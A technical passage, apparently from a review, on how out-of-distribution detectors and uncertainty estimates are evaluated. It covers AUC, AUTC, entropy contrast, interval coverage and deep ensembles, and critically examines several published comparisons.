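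The case for the AUTC is weaker. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC, but at 5% false alarms it misses more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN, which has the better AUC. The scale of the scores partly explains this. The mean ID score was 0.03 for SNGP and 0.45 for ODIN, and a lower mean ID score improves the AUTC whether or not it helps to tell ID from OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores affects the AUTC. If we divide the scores in the six-image example by 10, the AUTC is 0.38, and if we then stretch them to fill the range from 0 to 1, it improves to 0.27, although the detector has not changed.

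The mean scores of ID and OOD inputs can also be far apart even when the two sets of scores overlap heavily. Suppose one detector gives every ID input 0.25 and every OOD input 0.75, while another gives a score of 1 to a quarter of ID inputs and three quarters of OOD inputs, and 0 to the rest. Both have an AUTC of 0.25, but the first has an AUC of 1 and the second has an AUC of 0.75. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore propose using the AUTC alongside the AUC, and advise also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold.

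## Why can equally accurate models differ so much in detection?

Accuracy is an average over ID inputs. For a classifier that gives class $k$ the probability $f_k(x)$, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{ID}}\left[\arg\max_k f_k(x) = y\right]$$

Accuracy is computed only on ID inputs, so two classifiers that predict the same labels on those inputs have the same accuracy, however much they differ on OOD inputs. Their uncertainty scores on ID inputs can also differ, because accuracy depends only on which class ranks first. The AUC compares ID scores with OOD scores, so equally accurate models can have different AUCs.

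A small regression problem shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the ID inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the target equals the input, and the only OOD input is 10. Consider three ensembles of two members each, with the standard deviation between members as the uncertainty score:

| Ensemble | Its two members | Score at ID inputs | Score at 10 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x \pm x(x^2-1)(x^2-4)$ | 0 | 95,040 | 1 |
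| B | $x$ and $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | $x \pm 0.01(x-10)$ | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

In all three ensembles, the members' predictions average to exactly $x$ at every input. The ensembles make identical, perfect predictions, but their AUCs range from 0 to 1.

The architecture, the training procedure and any prior all limit how real networks behave away from the training data, so accuracy and detection might still improve together in practice. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

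### Six methods on three tasks

In December 2023 Roderick and colleagues compared six ways of drawing posterior samples:

- dropout;
- a deep-kernel Gaussian process, which applies an approximate Gaussian process to features that a network has learned;
- SNGP, which does the same with layers that roughly preserve distances;
- a parameter-regularised ensemble of ten networks, with a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random prior weights;
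- an output-regularised ensemble of ten networks, with a penalty that pulls each member towards the outputs of its own random prior network on unlabelled inputs;
- their own method, the generative posterior network (GPN), a single network that turns each random code into a posterior sample and has a similar output penalty.

Every method used the variance of the posterior samples as its detection score, which avoids a common source of confusion. Manchingal (2025) complains in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that researchers tend to use mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles, which makes the methods hard to compare.

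One of the three tasks was to predict the critical temperature of superconductors from 81 features, a regression problem. Materials with targets of at least 13.9 counted as ID and made up about 58% of the data. The other two tasks used familiar image dataset pairs, MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table gives each method's loss or accuracy on ID test data next to its AUC.

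| Method | Superconductor loss | AUC | MNIST accuracy | AUC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.11 | 0.58 | 98.9% | 0.97 | 64.8% | 0.71 |
| Deep-kernel GP | 0.13 | 0.50 | 98.9% | 0.99 | 79.3% | 0.76 |
| SNGP | 0.12 | 0.82 | 98.5% | 0.99 | 78.7% | 0.79 |
| Parameter-regularised ensemble | 0.12 | 0.92 | 99.1% | 0.97 | 76.4% | 0.49 |
| Output-regularised ensemble | 0.12 | 0.95 | 99.1% | 1.00 | 76.3% | 0.91 |
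| GPN | 0.12 | 0.96 | 99.1% | 1.00 | 75.8% | 0.96 |

On the superconductor data, the methods have almost the same loss, but their AUCs range from chance level to 0.96. Dropout has the lowest loss and the second-worst AUC. The MNIST results are of little use here because every method is close to the maximum on both measures.

On CIFAR-10 the best detector, GPN, is less accurate than every other method except dropout. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUC is −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only six methods, that is indistinguishable from no correlation. The two ensembles differ in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, or 10 of the 10,000 test images, but their AUCs are 0.49 and 0.91.

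### Training on the OOD dataset

That pair needs a large caveat, because GPN and the output-regularised ensemble were trained partly on unlabelled images, half of which came from the dataset later used as OOD (Fashion-MNIST for the MNIST task and SVHN for the CIFAR-10 task). The test images were new but came from the same two collections. In the CIFAR-10 task, the output penalty pulls the ensemble members towards different random functions on all the unlabelled images, while the labels push them to agree only on the CIFAR-10 half, so the members are in effect trained to disagree on SVHN images.

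A short calculation shows how much such a pool gives away. Let $p(x)$ be the density of ID images and $q(x)$ the density of OOD images. The pool is an even mixture of the two, so the ratio of its density to that of the labelled images is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,p(x) + \tfrac12\,q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This ratio rises with $q(x)/p(x)$, the quantity an ideal detector uses to rank inputs. An ordinary two-class network trained to tell the labelled images from the pool could therefore, given enough data, reach the best possible AUC without estimating epistemic uncertainty.

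Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data favour GPN, and they added the output-regularised ensemble so that another method would have the same advantage. They also argue that unlabelled data are often plentiful and often closer to what a system will meet in use. This is true of some applications, such as a hospital that has thousands of unlabelled scans from the machine on which it plans to run a model. But a shift is easier to detect when the detector has been given unlabelled examples of it than when nobody anticipated it. They did not test their detectors on a third image collection, such as CIFAR-100, so we don't know how close GPN would come to its score of 0.96 on kinds of OOD images that were missing from the unlabelled pool.

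The superconductor task has the same flaw, because the unlabelled data were the full training set, including the rows with targets below 13.9. The flaw seems to have mattered less in this task. The parameter-regularised ensemble was trained without those rows and still had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the output-regularised one.

### Tuning, network size and missing error bars

OOD data also influenced the choice of settings. For the image tasks, Roderick and colleagues ran each method with five strengths of regularisation and chose the model with both high accuracy and good OOD detection on validation data. This helped all six methods, so the AUCs probably overestimate performance on an unexpected shift. The parameter-regularised ensemble scored only 0.49 even with this help, which Roderick and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding a good prior over weights. Wang and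 colleagues found average AUCs of about 0.8 for ensembles on the same two datasets, which suggests that the low score reflects a problem with this particular ensemble rather than with ensembles in general.

The ensembles had two handicaps. First, Roderick and colleagues made each network narrower so that ten would fit on one graphics card. The fully connected layers had 128 units instead of 512 on the superconductor and MNIST tasks, and 256 instead of 512 on CIFAR-10. Two adjacent layers of 128 units have a sixteenth as many weights between them as two layers of 512. Second, the ensembles produced only 10 posterior samples per input, while the other methods produced 100. If the samples are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 10 of them has a typical error of 47%, against 14% for 100. This noise makes the ranking of inputs less reliable and tends to pull the AUC towards 0.5.

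None of the results have error bars. The choice of test images matters little on CIFAR-10, because with at least 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images it adds a standard error of at most 0.005 to an AUC. But we don't know how much the AUC would change if the same method were trained again from a different random start. GPN's lead over the output-regularised ensemble is 0.01 on the superconductor data and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and either could be luck.

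Finally, the CIFAR-10 networks were weak. They had three convolutional and four fully connected layers, and the best reached 79.3% accuracy, whereas a Wide ResNet, a much larger standard network, reaches about 96%. A network that misclassifies a quarter of familiar images will justifiably have high uncertainty on many of them, which makes OOD images harder to distinguish by their uncertainty.

Methods with similar accuracy can differ widely in detection, even when the two exposed methods are excluded. Among the other four, the superconductor losses lie between 0.11 and 0.13 while the AUCs range from 0.50 to 0.92. On CIFAR-10, SNGP and the parameter-regularised ensemble differ by 2.3 points in accuracy and 0.30 in AUC. However, these results do not support a reliable ranking of the methods. GPN's advantage over the four unexposed methods cannot be separated from the effect of its extra data,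 and its advantage over the output-regularised ensemble is too small to trust without repeated runs. The order of the unexposed methods also changes with the task, since the parameter-regularised ensemble is the best of them on superconductors and the worst on CIFAR-10. We also cannot tell from these results whether the spread in detection would be as wide among networks that are 96% accurate.

### Evidence that accuracy predicts detection

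Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Open-set recognition is OOD detection for new classes, and its usual rules forbid training on extra OOD data, which removes the problem of exposure. In their small-scale tests, they trained networks on some of a dataset's classes, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and used the remaining classes or those from another dataset as OOD inputs. They tested three detection methods: the top softmax probability and two versions of a method that measures distances between learned features. The correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.95.

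That figure pools several datasets, from MNIST to Tiny ImageNet. MNIST is easy to classify and its unseen digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. These differences between datasets could produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any single dataset.

The ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues is more convincing because it holds the dataset fixed. They tested networks of many designs, all trained to recognise the same thousand classes, on 1,000 unseen classes close in meaning to the training classes and 1,000 distant ones. The correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 and 1.00.

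They also deliberately improved accuracy to see how detection changed. They kept the same small network and used its top softmax probability as the score throughout, but trained for longer, with more varied image distortions, better learning-rate schedules and label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with something slightly lower. The AUC rose from 0.886 to 0.960 on SVHN, from 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.577 to 0.827 on Tiny ImageNet. They then switched to the network's top raw score and gave a leading specialised method the same training improvements. On average, the AUCs of the simple score and the specialised method were practically equal. Much of the apparent progress in detection methods may therefore have come from better classifiers.

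Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration explains the link. Standard training losses are lowest when the predicted probabilities are calibrated, so a network that generalises better should be closer to calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign that an input is OOD. The last step doesn't follow from calibration alone, because calibration, like accuracy, concerns only ID inputs. It also requires the features that help a network separate its own classes to separate new classes from them. This is plausible for a new species of bird but less so for a picture with nothing in common with the training data, which would fit the weaker correlation for distant classes.

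Two papers from 2026 report the same positive relation. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images and reports that accuracy and detection fell together as the training data was gradually reduced. Detection fell more sharply for near- and far-OOD images than for inputs that had little in common with the training images, which again suggests that good features matter most when the OOD inputs resemble the ID ones.

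*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) covers classifiers of brain signals recorded while people imagine movements. For a deep ensemble, better classifiers tended to be better detectors (rank correlation 0.586), but most were still poor at detection, with a median AUC of 0.542. Classification performance therefore indicates which of two models is likely to detect more, but not whether either is good enough to use.

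### Ensembles against larger single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger single network of equal accuracy does not. Their OOD data had the same classes as the training data but came from new collections or had artificial corruptions, so they measured how well models predict under covariate shift and did not test whether models can detect the shift.

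One study plotted error on familiar images against error on shifted ones for 137 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks, and ensembles. The ensembles followed the same linear trend as the single networks. An ensemble of four small ResNets and one wider network had the same average squared error in their predicted probabilities, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. They also improved on a single small ResNet for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar test set and 0.76 on the new one.

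A further result bears directly on detection. The members of an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the usual argument predicts. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain individually, the disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. Let $u$ be the average uncertainty of the single members and $v$ their disagreement. The evidence that the pair $(u, v)$ provides for a shift is

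$$\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u,v)}{p_{\text{ID}}(u,v)} = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u)}{p_{\text{ID}}(u)} \times \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(v \mid u)}{p_{\text{ID}}(v \mid u)}$$

If the disagreement $v$ has the same distribution for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs once $u$ is known, the last factor is 1, and adding $v$ does not improve a detector that already uses $u$.

This counts against the assumption that an ensemble's disagreement always adds information. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar classes, because every shifted image in the study still had a correct label. Some heavily corrupted images also didn't fit the pattern, though not consistently. The result is also specific to networks trained in the ordinary way. When Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0 than among the data, even at equal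 levels of noise. A different uncertainty method can therefore provide information that ordinary ensembles don't.

### One architecture, many training recipes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest recent test of the link between accuracy and detection. It applied 21 detection scores to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes, using eight OOD sets. The scores all work on a trained network without retraining it, and none involves ensembles or SNGP.

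Among networks with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level the original recipe achieves, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level there was almost no correlation (−0.08), and across all the networks it was 0.04. Most networks in the lower range were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network, which reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The correlation in that range may therefore partly reflect adversarial training rather than accuracy.

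Krumpl and colleagues attribute the slight decline to training recipes that regularise heavily, for example by blending pairs of images. These recipes improve accuracy but also compress the network's features and narrow the range of its top scores, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Detection performance fell considerably for detectors that rely on particular activation patterns, but barely fell for some that use statistics from many layers.

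Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUC to the type of OOD data and 21% to the particular pairing of network and detector, far more than to either the network or the detector alone. A detector that does well on one network may therefore do badly on another of similar accuracy. However, like Roderick and colleagues, they chose settings for the adjustable detectors using validation data that included OOD samples.

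### When accuracy helps

Because the AUC averages over ID inputs, we can split it by whether the network classifies each of them correctly. If $a$ is the accuracy, then

$$\text{AUC} = a \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare OOD inputs with correctly and wrongly classified ID inputs. Krumpl and colleagues measured both terms. The last column below shows how much the AUC would gain if accuracy rose from 76% to 96% and both terms stayed as they are.

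| Detection score | AUC, correct ID inputs | AUC, wrong ID inputs | Gain from 20 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.046 |
| Distance to nearest training images in feature space | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.010 |
| Feature statistics from many layers | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

A confidence score is low on OOD images and also on familiar images that the network gets wrong, so correcting those mistakes is enough to raise the AUC. A score that doesn't depend on whether the network is right doesn't benefit in this way, but it can still improve if the changes that raise accuracy also produce better features. Better features probably explain most of the gains that Vaze and colleagues found, which were several times larger than 0.046.

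Both routes assume that the score and the general style of training stay the same. A deeper ResNet or more training data improves the features, but the detector still uses them in the same way, so accuracy is a reasonable guide to detection in these cases. Switching to another uncertainty method changes how the posterior samples behave away from the data, which accuracy does not measure. Excluding dropout, the CIFAR-10 networks in the six-method comparison differ by at most 3.5 points in accuracy. Even with the gap of 0.23 that the top softmax probability shows between correct and wrong inputs, fewer mistakes would explain an AUC difference of only 0.008, but the actual AUCs differ by 0.47.

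## What do entropy contrast and interval width show that the AUC does not?

The AUC depends on the order of the scores but not on their size, which is sometimes an advantage. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the AUC to test how well confidence scores separate a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The scores may rank the answers well even if they can't be read as probabilities, in which case a calibration measure such as ECE would penalise them.

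But size matters to anyone who reads the probabilities. A doctor who sees "70% pneumonia" acts on that number, not on its rank among other patients' numbers. Size also matters to anyone who sets one threshold in advance. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) gives an example from image segmentation, where a network assigns each pixel to an object or the background. On some unfamiliar datasets, uncertainty can rise at most pixels, including correctly labelled ones, and the network then scores badly on a fixed-threshold measure. Its AUC for detecting mislabelled pixels still stayed above 0.7 on such datasets.

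### Entropy contrast

For a classifier, the simplest measure of size is the entropy contrast. It compares the mean predictive entropy $\bar H$ of OOD and ID inputs, either as a difference or as a ratio:

$$\Delta = \bar H_{\text{OOD}} - \bar H_{\text{ID}} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\bar H_{\text{OOD}}}{\bar H_{\text{ID}}}$$

With ten classes, entropy lies between 0 and $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats, so the difference cannot exceed 2.303. The ratio has no upper limit and can become very large when the ID mean is close to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so it is convenient for comparing scores in different units.

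Roderick and colleagues reported mean entropies for their six methods on both image tasks. The table adds the differences and ratios.

| Method | MNIST (ID) | Fashion-MNIST (OOD) | Difference | Ratio | CIFAR-10 (ID) | SVHN (OOD) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.444 | 0.435 | 49 | 0.103 | 0.233 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Deep-kernel GP | 0.091 | 1.223 | 1.132 | 13.4 | 0.027 | 0.372 | 0.345 | 13.8 |
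| SNGP | 2.300 | 2.300 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.847 | 0.472 | 2.3 |
| Parameter-regularised ensemble | 0.056 | 0.862 | 0.806 | 15.4 | 0.596 | 0.640 | 0.044 | 1.1 |
| Output-regularised ensemble | 0.070 | 2.075 | 2.005 | 29.6 | 0.468 | 2.090 | 1.622 | 4.5 |
| GPN | 0.280 | 2.032 | 1.752 | 7.3 | 0.629 | 2.246 | 1.617 | 3.6 |

The difference and the ratio can rank methods differently. On MNIST, dropout has by far the largest ratio, but only because its ID entropy is almost zero. Its difference is the second smallest, and its AUC of 0.97 ties for the lowest.

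On CIFAR-10, the difference between the entropies ranks the methods almost as the AUC does. Only GPN and the output-regularised ensemble, both trained on unlabelled SVHN images, swap places. GPN has the highest AUC, 0.96, with entropies of 0.629 and 2.246. The parameter-regularised ensemble is last on both measures, with an AUC of 0.49 and entropies of 0.596 and 0.640. The ratio of the entropies ranks the deep-kernel Gaussian process first, although its AUC is only the fourth highest.

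### A flat entropy with an AUC of 0.99

SNGP's mean entropy on MNIST was 2.300 for both digits and clothing, just below the 2.303 of an even split across ten classes, yet its AUC was 0.99. This is possible because Roderick and colleagues computed the AUC from the variance of the posterior samples, not from the entropy. The variance may be small for all images and still be slightly larger for nearly every piece of clothing than for nearly every digit.

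The probabilities themselves would be useless to a reader. SNGP classified 98.5% of the digits correctly, but its mean entropy was 2.300, which with ten classes implies that its top probability averaged at most about 0.12.

Roderick and colleagues noted SNGP's small contrast but did not test its cause. The contrast may be small because SNGP gave all ten digits nearly equal scores. If the right digit scores 0.22 higher than the other nine, and those nine are equal, the classification is correct, but softmax gives that digit a probability of only 0.12. Strong regularisation could make the scores this close, as could a correction that shrinks them to allow for uncertainty.

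Alternatively, the individual samples may have been confident but disagreed with each other, so that their average was flat. The entropy of 2.300 counts against this. If each of 100 samples put all its probability on a random digit, some digits would come up more often by chance, so the entropy of the average would be about 2.26.

Choosing the settings by accuracy and detection performance may also have contributed. If Roderick and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, neither criterion depended on the size of the probabilities, so a model with nearly flat probabilities could be selected. SNGP's probabilities are not always this flat. On CIFAR-10 its entropy rose from 0.375 to 0.847, the third-largest difference of the six, although Roderick and colleagues describe its contrast on the classification tasks as very small.

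### When low entropy means overconfidence

Roderick and colleagues want entropy to be low on ID data and high on OOD data, but low ID entropy is good only if the network is accurate.

Accuracy sets a minimum for the entropy of a calibrated network. If the top probability is $c$, the entropy satisfies

$$H \;\ge\; 2\ln 2\,(1-c) \;\approx\; 1.386\,(1-c)$$

For $c$ between ½ and 1, entropy is lowest when one other class has all the remaining probability. This two-class entropy is 0 at $c = 1$ and $\ln 2$ at $c = ½$, and it lies above the straight line between those points. Entropy also stays above the line for $c$ below ½. Because the bound is linear, it also holds for averages over many images.

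Dropout classified 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. If it were calibrated, its average confidence would be 0.648 and its mean entropy at least 1.386 × 0.352 = 0.488 nats. Its mean entropy was actually 0.103 nats. By the same bound, its average confidence was at least 1 − 0.103/1.386 = 0.926, which is 28 percentage points above its accuracy. This assumes that the reported entropy and accuracy both come from the averaged probabilities, as the paper's description of the entropy suggests.

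By the same calculation, the deep-kernel Gaussian process had an average confidence of at least 0.98, but its accuracy was only 79.3%. The other four methods had high enough entropy that they could be calibrated, but this does not prove that they are.

Entropy on in-distribution data can also be too high. GPN classified 99.1% of MNIST digits correctly, but its mean entropy was 0.280, which means its average confidence was at most about 96%.

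On OOD images, the bound shows how confident a model would have looked to a user. Dropout's entropy of 0.233 on SVHN means that it classified house numbers as animals and vehicles with an average confidence of at least 0.83. GPN's entropy of 2.246 means that its average confidence was at most about 0.21. The AUCs, 0.71 for dropout and 0.96 for GPN, show that GPN ranks the images better, but not that it is also much less confident on the unfamiliar ones.

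### How a large contrast can mislead

Like the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), the contrast compares two averages and ignores how much the scores vary within each group. Suppose we have four ID inputs and four OOD inputs, and two uncertainty scores:

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs | Difference | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 12 | 2, 5, 6, 47 | 10 | 3 | 0.69 |

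Score B has the larger contrast by either definition, but it ranks 5 of the 16 pairs wrongly. Its contrast comes from a single OOD input with a score of 47. The other three OOD inputs average 4.3, below the ID mean of 5.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give a formula for the effect of spread. If the logarithms of the scores are roughly normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in each group, then

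$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{m_{\text{OOD}} - m_{\text{ID}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{OOD}}^2 + s_{\text{ID}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Under the same assumption, the ratio of the mean scores is

$$R = \exp\left(m_{\text{OOD}} - m_{\text{ID}} + \frac{s_{\text{OOD}}^2 - s_{\text{ID}}^2}{2}\right)$$

More spread among the OOD scores raises the ratio of the mean OOD score to the mean ID score but moves the AUC towards 0.5. Suppose both sets of scores are log-normal, the median OOD score is twice the median ID score, and the log scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each set. The ratio is then 2 and the AUC is 0.84. If the OOD standard deviation rises to 1.5 and the medians stay the same, the ratio grows to 5.4 but the AUC falls to 0.67.

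### Intensive-care patients and newborns

Toure and Stephens found a mismatch between ratio and AUC in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. They trained models to predict from 44 features whether an adult in intensive care would die, and used newborns' records as OOD inputs. Before the test, they set each newborn's age, and weight where present, to the adult average, so that these features would not distinguish newborns from adults.

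They compared four scores. One was based on the top softmax probability, and the other three were epistemic:

- mutual information;
- the variance score, which adds up the variance of each class's probability across the samples;
- their own normalised score, which divides each class's variance by twice its mean probability before adding, and approximates mutual information.

The table shows the results for a deep ensemble of five networks and for a Bayesian network.

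| Score | Ensemble ratio | Ensemble AUC | Bayesian ratio | Bayesian AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1.68 | 0.701 | 1.24 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 2.32 | 0.752 | 1.61 | 0.802 |
| Variance score | 2.72 | 0.750 | 1.71 | 0.778 |
| Normalised score | 2.31 | 0.753 | 1.62 | 0.815 |

In the ensemble, the variance score had the largest ratio and the lowest AUC of the three epistemic scores. But its AUC was only 0.003 below the best, and Toure and Stephens trained just one ensemble, so another training run could reverse the order. It is safer to conclude only that the larger ratio came with no visible gain in detection. The AUC gap was wider for the Bayesian network, averaging 0.037 over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 for the two scores.

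The ratio is also a poor guide to the AUC across models and datasets. The ensemble had higher ratios than the Bayesian network for all three epistemic scores, but lower AUCs. When Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, mutual information was 5.92 times as high on KMNIST as on Fashion-MNIST. Its AUC was 0.724, lower than the 0.802 on the hospital data, where the ratio was 1.61.

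They attribute the variance score's weakness to the limits on a probability's variance. If a class has mean probability $\mu$, the variance cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so it must be small when the average prediction is close to 0 or 1, however much the samples disagree in relative terms. With two classes, both probabilities have the same variance $v$, and the normalised score simplifies to

$$\frac{v}{2\mu} + \frac{v}{2(1-\mu)} = \frac{v}{2\mu(1-\mu)}$$

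The normalised score is half the variance divided by the maximum variance possible at the same average risk. For example, an adult might have an average predicted risk of 0.5 with a variance of 0.02, and a newborn a risk of 0.02 with a variance of 0.004. The variance score is 0.04 for the adult and 0.008 for the newborn, so it wrongly ranks the adult, the familiar patient, as more uncertain. The normalised score correctly ranks the newborn as more uncertain, at 0.10 compared with 0.04 for the adult.

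### Two ensembles with different scales

The difference and the ratio led to opposite conclusions when Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) compared a singular-value ensemble with a deep ensemble in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. A singular-value ensemble starts from one pretrained network and splits each weight matrix into directions and their strengths (the singular values). The members share the directions but learn their own strengths, so the ensemble needs few extra parameters.

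| Score | Ensemble | ID mean | OOD mean | Difference | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Deep | 0.451 | 1.247 | 0.796 | 2.8 | 0.819 |
| | Singular-value | 0.578 | 1.728 | 1.150 | 3.0 | 0.839 |
| Mutual information | Deep | 0.110 | 0.354 | 0.244 | 3.2 | 0.825 |
| | Singular-value | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 3.4 | 0.827 |

The difference between mean mutual information on OOD and ID images is about 13 times as large for the deep ensemble as for the singular-value ensemble, but the ratio of the two means is slightly smaller and the AUCs are nearly equal. Turkoglu and colleagues interpret the singular-value ensemble's higher ratio as a sign that its members disagree mainly where disagreement is informative. The evidence for this is thin, because the results come from a single run and the singular-value ensemble's ID mean of 0.007 has only one significant digit.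 The figures would fit equally well if its members simply disagreed about one fourteenth as much as the deep ensemble's on all images.

The scale still matters when setting a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 nats lies between the deep ensemble's two means. The same threshold would flag at most 13% of the OOD images with the singular-value ensemble, because their scores average 0.026 and cannot exceed 0.2 more often than that.

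The scale also depends on how the developers set up the ensemble, so more disagreement among its members is not a sign of a better estimate. In a test on flower photographs, Turkoglu and colleagues varied the size of the random changes they made to each member's strengths before training. With no changes, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was zero. Changes of about 1% gave 0.039 nats, and changes of about 10% gave 0.106 nats but cut accuracy from 94.8% to 76.3%.

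### Which scores researchers use

Mukhoti and colleagues listed the scores used in ten papers on OOD detection. Six papers used the top softmax probability of a single network. Three used the top averaged probability and three used predictive entropy, with some overlap. Only two used mutual information, both alongside predictive entropy. None of the ten examined whether ambiguous ID inputs might be confused with OOD inputs. The list was not exhaustive, so the counts show common practice, not exact proportions.

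Either predictive entropy or mutual information can give the higher AUC, depending on the network. Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-100 and tested them on SVHN. With VGG-16, an older image network, the AUC was 0.796 for predictive entropy and 0.721 for mutual information. With ResNet-50, mutual information was slightly better, at 0.842 against 0.834.

### Interval width and coverage

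In regression, we can measure the size of the uncertainty by the width of an interval around the prediction. For each superconductor in the test data, Roderick and colleagues drew 100 posterior samples and used the range of the middle 95% of the predictions as the interval. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. They reported width only for ID materials and coverage only for OOD materials.

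| Method | Width, ID | Coverage, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.32 | 15.9% |
| Deep-kernel GP | 0.74 | 34.1% |
| SNGP | 1.45 | 86.0% |
| Parameter-regularised ensemble | 0.26 | 84.7% |
| Output-regularised ensemble | 0.26 | 76.5% |
| GPN | 0.32 | 84.8% |

Dropout's and GPN's intervals are equally wide on familiar materials but differ greatly in coverage on unfamiliar ones. Because the OOD targets all lie below the training range, an interval covers one only if it extends below every labelled value the model has seen. GPN's intervals usually did, unlike dropout's. GPN had access to the unlabelled OOD materials, but the parameter-regularised ensemble achieved almost the same coverage without that access.

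SNGP has the highest coverage, but its ID intervals are 5.6 times as wide as those of the ensembles. Wide intervals make high coverage easy, since an infinitely wide one covers everything. Roderick and colleagues also chose settings for this task by validation loss and coverage, with no penalty for width. SNGP's AUC of 0.82 means that its variance was usually higher on OOD materials, but it doesn't measure how much higher. We would also need SNGP's OOD width to tell whether its intervals widened substantially on unfamiliar materials or were wide everywhere.

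Narrow ID intervals are not necessarily good either. Roderick and colleagues did not report how many ID targets the intervals covered, but we can estimate this roughly by assuming that the reported loss is the mean squared error in the same units as the widths, and that the errors are normal. A loss of 0.12 then means a typical error of 0.35. The ensembles' intervals extend 0.13 to either side of the prediction on average, so they would cover only about 29% of ID targets. GPN's would cover about 36% and SNGP's about 96%. Intervals from posterior samples leave out the noise in the targets, so even those from a perfect posterior might cover fewer than 95% of targets. But a user who took the ensembles' intervals as 95% prediction intervals would greatly overestimate their coverage.

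### Ten samples and a 95% interval

The ensembles' figures also need a correction, because their ten samples, one per member, are too few for a 95% interval. Suppose the posterior is exact, so that the true value behaves like an eleventh draw from the same distribution as the ten predictions. It is then equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the sorted list, and it lies outside the range of the predictions if it is lowest or highest. Even the full range of the predictions therefore covers the true value only 9/11 of the time, or 82%. With 100 samples, the middle 95% would cover it about 93% of the time.

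The parameter-regularised ensemble's coverage of 84.7% is therefore slightly above what ten draws from an exact posterior would give, while GPN's 84.8% is well below what 100 draws would give. Their similar coverage does not mean the two posteriors are equally good.

Ten samples also make the intervals narrower. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the middle 95% is $3.92s$ wide. If we interpolate between the sorted values in the usual way, the estimated width averages about $3.7s$ with 100 samples but only about $2.8s$ with ten. With 100 members, the ensembles' width of 0.26 would thus have been about 0.34, slightly more than GPN's 0.32.

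## How do ensembles turn disagreement into uncertainty?

The ensembles in that comparison had only ten posterior samples because every sample was a separately trained network. The plain deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues works as follows:

1. Give several networks of the same design different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
2. Train each network on the whole dataset, with the examples in its own random order.
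3. For a new input, average the networks' predicted probabilities. In regression, combine their predictions into one normal distribution that has the mean and total variance of the mixture.
4. Measure how much the networks disagree.

For classification they measured disagreement by how far each member's probabilities lie from the average:

$$D = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_k p_{m,k}\,\ln\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

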